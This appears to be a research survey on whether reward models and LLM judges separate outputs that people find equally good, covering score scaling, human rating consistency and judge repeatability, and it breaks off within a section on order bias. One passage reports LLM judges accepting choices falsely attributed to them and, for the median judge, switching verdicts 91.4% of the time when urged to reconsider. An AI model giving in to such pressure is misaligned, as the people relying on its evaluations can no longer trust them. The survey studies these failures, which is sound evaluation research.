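# Do reward model and judge scores distinguish outputs that people find equivalent?

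## What do the scores measure, and when are two outputs equivalent?

Many of the tasks people give a large language model (LLM), such as writing a summary or giving advice, have better and worse answers but none that a program can mark right or wrong. Paying people to rate every output costs too much, so developers use two kinds of automatic evaluator. A reward model is trained on people's choices between outputs to give any output a single number. An LLM judge is an ordinary LLM prompted to score one output or choose between two. Developers use scores from both kinds to train new models and rank existing ones.

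A reward model almost never gives two different outputs the same score, even when people find them equally good, and an LLM judge required to pick a winner nearly always does. The score gap is the difference between the scores one evaluator gives to two outputs for the same prompt. Whether a gap is meaningful depends on its size relative to the error in the scores and on what "equally good" means, which researchers test in at least four ways.

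### How an output gets its score

Reward models learn from pairs of outputs, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe. A person reads two outputs for one prompt and picks the better one. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score, and run it on both outputs. They adjust the weights to reduce the loss −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen output scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

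Developers usually keep only the direction of each choice, as Lambert notes, even where raters also recorded how strongly they felt. A rater who hesitated and a rater who was certain thus leave the same record. The reward model can pick up the strength of a preference only indirectly, from how often raters disagree over similar pairs. (Some preference models do make room for ties, but the standard one does not.)

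An LLM judge needs no such training. In pairwise judging, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. A widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench also allows a tie and instructs the judge to ignore the outputs' length and order. In pointwise judging, it reads one output at a time and rates it, say from 1 to 10. The gap between two outputs is then the difference between their ratings.

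The two formats can give quite different results for the same outputs. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether evaluators can tell when a chatbot makes suitable use of a user's history. It used both formats on 403 pairs, each with one suitable response and one containing a known error. In pointwise rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, evaluators gave both responses the same score in 35.9% of pairs. In pairwise judging, with each pair shown in both orders, they chose the suitable response 89.0% of the time. The same evaluators could therefore detect a difference in many of the pairs they had scored as tied.

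Developers use scores to improve outputs in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they sample n outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In policy optimization, the model generates outputs, the evaluator scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The KL distance measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Developers track this distance during policy optimization and often subtract a penalty for it from the score.

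### From a gap to a preference

The loss above comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each output a hidden strength and treats people's choices as noisy evidence about those strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Here the gap is A's score minus B's. The formula turns any gap into a predicted share of choices:

| Score gap | Predicted share who prefer the higher-scored output |
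|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 90% |

Perception research usually treats the 75% share in the table, midway between guessing and certainty, as the threshold for a just noticeable difference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) bases its quality scale on this threshold. It uses a closely related model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which has a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Two units on that scale correspond to 91%, and two steps of 1.10 in the table correspond to 90%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

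They also object to the word "noticeable", because an image with blur and an image with noise look plainly different, yet people may find them equally far from a perfect picture. Since their experiments measure perceived quality, they call the unit a "just objectionable difference". Likewise, two essays can have almost no sentences in common and still be equally good.

The shares in the table are predictions, such as that 55 in 100 raters would choose the higher-scored output when the gap is 0.2. They hold only if the reward model's gaps match the choices of the raters in question, and checking that requires real votes.

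Only the difference between two outputs' scores on the same prompt has meaning, because only that difference enters the reward model's loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3.1 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and an output that scores 3.1 on one prompt need not be better than an output that scores 1.4 on another. Much the same is true when researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores to a judge's pairwise verdicts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents and treats the fitted scores as relative preferences within one task, not as a quality scale shared across tasks.

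Raw score gaps are not comparable between reward models either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader model, with the scale of the logistic curve fixed at 1. In effect, the unit of reward then depends on how inconsistent the raters' choices are. The same difference in quality produces a larger gap in a reward model fitted to careful raters who seldom disagree than in one fitted to hasty raters, and both models can be right about their own raters.

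Training choices also change the scale of the scores. For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted a margin from the gap inside the loss when raters had a strong preference, which pushes the scores of such pairs further apart. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model need only preserve the correct order of outputs, so any transformation that keeps the order is acceptable. Doubling every score doesn't change any best-of-n choice, but it turns a gap of 1.10 into 2.20 and a predicted 75% into 90%. A gap of 0.5 from one reward model may therefore reflect a stronger preference than a gap of 2 from another. Comparing them requires dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores or, better, checking each against human choices.

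A judge's points on a 1–10 scale can't be converted to preferences until someone fits a conversion. Nothing in the prompt links a point to the share of raters who would prefer an output, and the steps need not be equal. Moving from 8 to 9 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model that estimates a separate threshold for each step and the severity of each judge. According to the paper, treating the points as evenly spaced can reverse estimated effects, and more data will not fix this error.

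Judge scores also cluster on a few values. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred response a strictly higher rating in only 50.1% of pairs. A finer scale may not help much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Its pointwise scores tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, compared with 3.9% under a pairwise prompt that explicitly allowed ties.

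Researchers can use a sample of human ratings to build the missing conversion from a judge's scores to people's scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) does this by matching the distribution of the judge's scores to that of people's scores. The conversion holds for the judge and the kind of material used to fit it.

### Four tests of equivalence

Two outputs are equivalent here if people show no stable preference between them. Experiments establish this in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

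One way to identify equivalent outputs is to let raters call a tie. This is direct, but the verdict depends on how large a difference a rater thinks is worth reporting. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated raters who answered "no preference" whenever the perceived difference fell below a personal threshold, which averaged 0.7 units on their scale. At that difference, raters forced to choose would pick the better output about 68% of the time, a modest but real preference. When they split the tie votes evenly between the two outputs, the estimated differences were always too small. They concluded that raters should have to choose, at least when the analysis has no model of ties. A tie verdict is good evidence that a rater does not care much about the difference, but weaker evidence that the rater has no preference.

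When raters can't choose a tie, equivalence appears as an even split of votes, which takes many votes to establish. If one output gets 55% of the votes, it takes about 380 votes for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split, so a two-to-one vote among three raters is little evidence of whether the outputs are equivalent.

Raters can split evenly because each of them is unsure which output is better and picks more or less at random, so the same rater might pick differently on another day. This case is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "equally good".

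An even split can also come from firm but opposite tastes. For example, half the raters may prefer a short answer and half a thorough one, and all of them would choose the same way again. The votes split evenly, as they would if every rater were in doubt, and the Bradley-Terry gap is zero in both cases. The Thurstone model in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk can't separate the two cases either, because it combines disagreement between raters and variation within one rater in a single normal distribution. To separate doubt from taste, an experimenter has to show the same pair to the same people more than once, and few preference datasets include such repeats. A large score gap is suspicious when raters are in doubt, but when their tastes conflict, it may mean that the evaluator's scores favor one group's taste.

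The remaining test treats two outputs as equivalent if both are verifiably correct, regardless of raters' preferences. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 prompts with more than one correct answer, in a subset called Ties. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should give red and green similar scores. Part of the score for this subset depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Both quantities come from the same reward model, so multiplying all its scores by a positive constant doesn't change the result. But correctness is enough to establish equivalence only when it is all that people care about. That is plausible for colors of the rainbow, but two valid proofs of a theorem can differ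 a good deal in clarity, and readers may reliably prefer one of them.

### Reliability, noise and persistent error

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from noise. The usual estimate for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. Below 0.5, the unwanted variance is larger than the variance of interest. Researchers often call values above 0.8 or 0.9 good or excellent.

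The coefficient has two main versions, absolute agreement and consistency. If one judge always rates a point higher than another, this difference lowers absolute agreement but does not affect consistency. Consistency is more relevant to score gaps, because subtracting one of a judge's scores from another cancels that judge's constant leniency.

When raters choose between categories, such as "A is better" or "B is better", researchers measure their agreement with coefficients that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, is their observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing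 ratings. Both coefficients measure agreement between raters, so a low value can reflect doubt or conflicting tastes.

These coefficients all depend on the outputs being scored as well as on the evaluator. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality difference and 30% measurement error, and treats low values as a sign that a model cannot serve as a judge. Zhu (2026) disputes that interpretation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed a standard internal-consistency coefficient on its verdicts. The coefficient was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 only by changing how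 much the answers differed in quality. When outputs are all about equally good, even an accurate evaluator will show low reliability, because there is little real variation to detect.

A reliability figure becomes more useful once it is back in the units of the score. Medical researchers do this routinely with health questionnaires, and de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give the formulas. Take an evaluator whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.75:

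- The standard error of one score is 1.0 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5.
- A gap contains the noise of two scores, so its standard error is √2 × 0.5 = 0.71.
- The smallest detectable gap, which noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time, is 1.96 × 0.71, or about 1.4.

Two equally good outputs could thus easily show any gap below 1.4 by chance. The calculation assumes that the noise is about the same for both scores and independent between them. The standard error also depends less than the reliability does on which outputs are scored. If the same evaluator scored a narrower set of outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, its reliability would fall to 0.31, but the standard error would still be 0.5 and the smallest detectable gap still 1.4.

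With enough repeated scoring, an evaluator can detect a gap that no reader would care about. De Vet and colleagues stress the difference between detectable and important changes in patients, whose own judgment has to decide which changes matter. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* documents how often researchers still confuse the two.

The figure of 1.4 also accounts only for run-to-run noise, the variation that appears when the same evaluator scores the same output again. Averaging reduces this noise, so with 16 runs per output the smallest detectable gap in the example drops to about 0.35. Averaging does not reduce persistent error, which is a departure from human-judged quality that recurs in every run, such as a consistent bias toward longer answers. If that bias adds 0.7 to the longer of two equally good answers, the gap is too small to detect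 after one run but detectable after 16, so the extra runs make a false difference in quality look real.

Repeated scoring cannot expose an error that recurs every time, because such an error looks just like a property of the output. In Zhu's data, the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that an answer did not contain and missed only 0.1% of those it did. Its errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised the coefficient to 0.522 from the 0.470 that scattered errors would have given. A reward model with fixed weights returns practically the same score each time, so nearly all of its error is persistent.

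Using several evaluators helps to the extent that their persistent errors differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect with 350,000 judgments by nine LLM judges, who rated the outputs of 42 systems on a 0–5 scale. It compared systems' average scores, not single outputs, but the same logic applies. Part of the error comes from particular judges favoring particular systems, and adding test questions doesn't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited questions, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be detectable. The median improvement that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points. The panel included one deliberately weak judge, which makes the detectable difference larger than it would be with a current panel. Pairwise judging nearly eliminated this part of the error but introduced a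 persistent order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

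## How finely can people tell outputs apart?

Researchers check score gaps against people's choices, so inconsistency in those choices limits how small a gap they can check. People may disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Researchers have often studied disagreement between people, but they have rarely asked the same person twice.

### One person, asked twice

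One of the few that did is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. They had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

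| First verdict | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall share runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people. The 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. The measure also counts a move to "about the same" as a change, so the 24 changes may not all be reversals. These pairs should have been fairly easy to tell apart, though, because an LLM picked them, 15 from each participant's 100, for their substantial differences. Choices between more similar answers would probably be less stable.

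Suppose a person judges each pair of outputs twice, has to choose each time, and picks their favorite with probability p. Their two choices would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. This person would have a real but unreliable preference on every pair. Someone who chose at random on 64% of the pairs and always made the same choice on the rest would also agree with themselves 68% of the time.

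Machine translation has larger samples. In the field's 2016 evaluation, judges repeated 1,045 of their own comparisons of Czech-to-English translations and gave the same verdict, ties included, in 67.0% of them (kappa 0.50). Between different judges, kappa in such rankings is typically about 0.3, according to *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found a similar pattern when annotators marked techniques of social influence in texts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 between a person's earlier and later labels and about 0.32 between different people.

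In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call such ratings non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because they were asked, without having an opinion. They classified 25 of 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, but they had selected those 44 for their inconsistency, so the share does not apply to ratings in general.

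Ratings of single outputs may also exaggerate the problem. Someone who gives every reply a higher score on Tuesday than on Monday will look inconsistent even if their ranking never changes. Comparing two replies side by side removes this drift.

People seem to see differences reliably, even when their preferences shift. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had eight people rate how similar two responses were, from 1 to 5, without judging which was better. When the two responses were identical, they gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, none of their 72 repeated ratings moved by more than one point. Memory may have helped, because the repeats came within the same session, sometimes only a dozen items later. Still, the stability of these ratings suggests that preferences shift largely because people are inconsistent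 about how much a difference matters.

### What agreement between people can show

Disagreement between people is easier to measure because it doesn't require a second session. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected votes on 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. They kept only the two best reports for each question. At least three of 16 experts, all with a master's degree or higher, read both reports and had to pick one. This was supposed to take 10 to 15 minutes. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, for a kappa of 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.35 in the arts to 0.50 in law. Low-confidence pairs could be sent back for new votes, so agreement on the first votes may have been lower.

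An agreement rate of 71.4% seems to mean that experts usually see a real difference, but very different collections of pairs can produce it:

- In every pair, about 83% of experts prefer one report and 17% the other. Two experts then agree with probability 0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714. No pair is equivalent.
- Experts split evenly on 57% of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. They agree half the time on the even pairs and always on the others, which gives 0.572 × 0.5 + 0.428 = 0.714. More than half of the pairs are equivalent, by the test of an even split.

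Counting unanimous pairs does not help. Three raters form three pairs of raters. If all three vote the same way, all three of those pairs agree, and if they split two to one, only one does. With u as the share of unanimous verdicts, the agreement rate a is therefore u + (1 − u)/3, so u = (3a − 1)/2. An agreement rate of 71.4% always means 57.1% unanimity, whatever collection the votes came from. (Lv and colleagues report 57.8%. The small excess may come from pairs with a fourth vote.)

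Three raters per pair thus cannot show whether a dataset is full of equivalent outputs or contains none, however many pairs they judge. Four are enough in principle, and with five the difference is plain:

| Votes | Every pair 83/17 | 57% of pairs even, the rest unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, 3–0 | 57% | 57% |
| Three raters, 2–1 | 43% | 43% |
| Five raters, 5–0 | 39% | 46% |
| Five raters, 4–1 | 41% | 18% |
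| Five raters, 3–2 | 20% | 36% |

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these votes. Since their own evaluator matched the majority vote in 65.7% of test pairs, they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. That is right if the votes come from the collection with even splits, where even a perfect predictor would match the majority only 71.4% of the time. But if they come from the 83/17 collection, an evaluator that always chose the more popular report would match the majority of three votes 92% of the time, so Lv and colleagues' evaluator could still improve a lot.

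Other results also suggest that human agreement is not a fixed ceiling. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected four votes on each of 1,752 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. A single rater matched the most common vote of the other three 67.0% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with access to a human-written answer did so 67.9% of the time. The margin is tiny, but an evaluator can predict the typical vote better than an individual voter does, because it doesn't have to share any one person's quirks.

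Real datasets probably lie between the two collections. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 23 pairs, and agreement on a single pair ranged from 0.40, about as low as it can go with so few raters, to 1.00. So some pairs split raters evenly and others are unanimous. But the experimenters chose nearly all of these pairs because LLM judges had disagreed about them, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is. Few datasets have many more votes per pair, although Infinity-Chat has 25.

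Agreement also varies with the material. Lyu and colleagues found the lowest rate, 59.5%, for open questions and the highest, 74.3%, for reasoning over numerical data. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), two people agreed on 94.4% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40.0% for prompts rewritten to suit a particular user. The second figure is weak evidence because its margin of error is 43 points. Agreement was probably lower on the rewritten prompts because raters had to guess someone else's tastes.

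Nine people rated 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. This is far above the agreement in the preference studies. But a correlation is higher when the responses vary more in quality, so this one does not show that the nine would agree on which of two similar responses is better.

### Disagreement over ties

A forced choice doesn't show whether a rater saw any difference in quality, so some studies allow ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. Agreement among the remaining five was 0.47, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other chose one answer as better. When both chose an answer, they agreed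 well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

Ties account for even more of the disagreement in two other papers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs of chatbot responses and gave the same verdict on 70%. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so about 85% of their disagreements involved a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two of them gave exactly the same verdict 44.0% of the time and contradicted each other 10.0% of the time, so about 82% of their disagreements involved a tie.

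If these raters had been forced to choose, and had flipped a coin whenever they would have called a tie, opposite verdicts would have risen from 4.5% to at least 17% in the chatbot study and from 10% to at least 33% in the study of research ideas. The 29% disagreement among Lv and colleagues' experts falls between the 17% and 33% estimates. The comparison is rough because the materials differ, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in forced choices comes from pairs that at least one rater would have called a tie.

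This is evidence that raters were unsure rather than divided by taste, since raters with firm but opposite tastes would still contradict each other when they could call a tie. But it does not settle which of the two collections is closer to the truth, because raters who all leaned weakly toward the same output would also call many ties and seldom contradict each other.

Raters also differ widely in how readily they call a tie. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, one rater called no ties when comparing translated documents for accuracy, while another called 15 in 50. Tie rates vary between studies too. Casu and colleagues' annotators called ties 23% of the time. Lyu and colleagues' annotators could call a tie when two responses were indistinguishable in quality, but did so only 4.9% of the time. Part of this difference must come from the pairs, since some sets of outputs are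 closer in quality than others. A tie rate alone therefore can't show how many pairs are equivalent.

Lv and colleagues banned ties because, in their pilot studies, ties clustered on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. They used majority votes to resolve the remaining ambiguity. This makes sense if the aim is a clean label for every pair, but it makes score gaps harder to check because a majority label hides how close the vote was.

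Annotators' reading behavior may preserve some of the lost information. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded this behavior as annotators compared responses. Those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper interprets as a sign of indecision. Rereading, by contrast, was more common among annotators who agreed. These are correlations, and a hard pair could cause both the switching and the disagreement. Even so, dataset builders who recorded such behavior could flag doubtful choices without collecting a second vote.

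### Choices that people do not notice changing

Another test secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap choice blindness, and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in preference annotation. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset released by Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. It had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible.

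Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Participants who didn't report a swap may still have had a preference. They may have forgotten which text they chose, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. They wrote reasons for the 182 undetected swaps. In 69 cases, the reason matched the response they had originally chosen and not the one in front of them, so they still remembered something about their choice. In 42, it matched the swapped response. The other 71 reasons were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". LLM raters did the initial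 sorting, and Wu notes that further human checks would help. Nine participants who had never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

Earlier experiments also suggest that indifference does not generally explain why people miss swaps. People missed 87% of swaps between photographs of different faces, and half to two-thirds of swaps in their answers to moral questions, where many presumably had real opinions. Missed swaps between chatbot responses are therefore weak evidence that people found the responses equivalent. The identical-response test in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also supports this conclusion, since people readily recognize whether two texts are the same when they can see both. Wu's participants had to compare the text on the screen with one they remembered, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

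The 42 reasons that matched the swapped response are harder to explain by silence or politeness. At least some of those preferences must have been weak enough for a false record to override them. Wu also cites research in which people's later choices between faces followed the swapped choice rather than the original one. A direct test of equivalence would have participants choose between the same two responses again, with and without a swap in between. If swaps mostly went unnoticed on pairs where people also changed their choices without a swap, indifference would be a better explanation. Wu leaves such repeat judgments to future work.

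Participants made their choice before the swap, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded that choice correctly, so 91% is not an error rate for preference labels.

Wu also tested whether 15 LLM judges would accept a choice they had not made. Each judge compared 200 pairs and explained its choices, and a follow-up message then calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine judges accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Their resistance depended partly on having their explanations in the conversation to check, as people's probably does. When the first reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six judges still rejected nearly every false attribution. When a message instead stated the judges' choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time.

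### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how unstable preference labels affect reward models by training two small ones, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after flipping a random share of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy changed little. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the chosen response fell by 0.9 percentage points, but it ranked 11% of pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

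The Bradley-Terry model should produce part of this shrinkage. If 75% of people prefer one response and 16% of the votes are flipped, about 67% of the recorded votes favor it, and the matching score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.70. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it cannot show whether a reward model's gaps are the right size.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. In two more tests, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, first for the pairs with the largest score gaps and then for those with the smallest. Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps changed 23% of the smaller model's verdicts. Flipping those with the smallest gaps changed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% changed by flipping half of all labels at random.

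Wu takes this as a warning, because unstable preferences seem most likely in close pairs. But the result is also evidence that the original labels carried information and that many of those pairs were not equivalent. If people had chosen at random between the two responses, flipping the labels would only have replaced one set of random labels with another, and the model should have lost little. The experiment also overstates the harm from ordinary indecision, because it reversed every close label it selected, whereas an undecided person would get some of them right by chance. And the pairs were close in a reward model's scores, but people may not find the same pairs hard.

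Wu also used the damaged reward models for best-of-n sampling. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, then gave the selected responses a gold score. Selecting with a reward model trained on undamaged labels raised the gold score by 0.335. When half the labels were flipped, which leaves no information about preferences in them, the gain was about zero. No people rated the selected responses, so the loss of quality was measured only by a reward model.

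The proxy score still rose with the number of responses, even for the reward model trained on random labels. This follows from taking the maximum, since the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. After training on random labels, the smaller model's ranking of responses partly reflected their length, with a correlation of 0.39.

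## How much does an LLM judge's score change when the output does not?

In the few studies that checked, people who compared the same outputs twice changed about a third of their choices. An LLM judge can repeat a judgment many times with no memory of the earlier ones, so its inconsistency is much easier to measure than a person's. Researchers have repeated judgments under identical conditions and after changing the temperature, the order of the outputs, the wording of the prompt or the judge itself.

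### Repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, with the same prompt and settings. The judges could pick either conversation or call a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Any two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time on average, not much better than the 67% or 68% that people managed on other material.

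Alpha depended heavily on the task. When the same judges only classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, alpha was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 closely matched pairs of responses 50 times each, with the order of the responses randomized. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the pairs, but on 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The highest rate for any pair was 56%, which can exceed half because the judge could also call a tie.

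Both judges are small, older OpenAI models. No human labeled the pairs as equal. Yagubyan chose them to be close, and the evidence that they were comes from the judges' own average ratings of the two sets of responses, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Some of the flips may therefore be mistakes about real differences.

### Temperature

Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Yagubyan's main experiment used a temperature of 1. Lowering it to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

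Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers run the model. If the order of the responses still varied between these trials, order effects could explain some of the flips too. But server differences do exist. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the same outputs ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Its scores for one output still had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

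Other judges are more consistent at this setting. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 judges with three prompts each, and agreement over five runs never fell below 95.5%. Larger models were not always more consistent, since the small Gemma 2 did better than GPT-4o.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the best figures for strong recent judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0, including leading models of spring 2026. On MT-Bench, test-retest reliability was 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.56 at best. The improvement can't be credited to better models alone, because the temperature also differed and Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that many of these models write before they answer. Reasoning gives a sampled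 run more chances to end in a different verdict, so a judge that reasons at a higher temperature may well be less repeatable.

Sampling changes scores less when the answers are easy to check. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, ran the open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B five times at temperature 0.7. The judge gave 86% to 90% of answers the same score every time, and the average over all 9,045 answers moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Run-to-run noise can be negligible in a benchmark average and still change which of two outputs scores higher.

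Setting a judge's temperature to 0 can hide its uncertainty. A judge that picks output A in 55% of sampled runs may pick A every time without sampling, so repeated runs no longer show that it was nearly undecided. Turning off sampling also doesn't seem to make verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared verdicts with human labels of whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and found that accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower without sampling than in an average sampled run. They take this as evidence that turning off sampling hurts, but the differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs did better, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

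### Order of presentation

Many judges change their verdict when the two outputs swap places. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of the outputs in 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading comparisons. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for four releases of the larger MiniMax M2. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts.

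Norman and colleagues found a median of about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 3.5% and 3.8% of their verdicts on MT-Bench, and fewer still on JudgeBench. The same experiments show how little repeatability reveals about this error:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability on MT-Bench | Distance of the first response's win rate from 50% |
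|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points |

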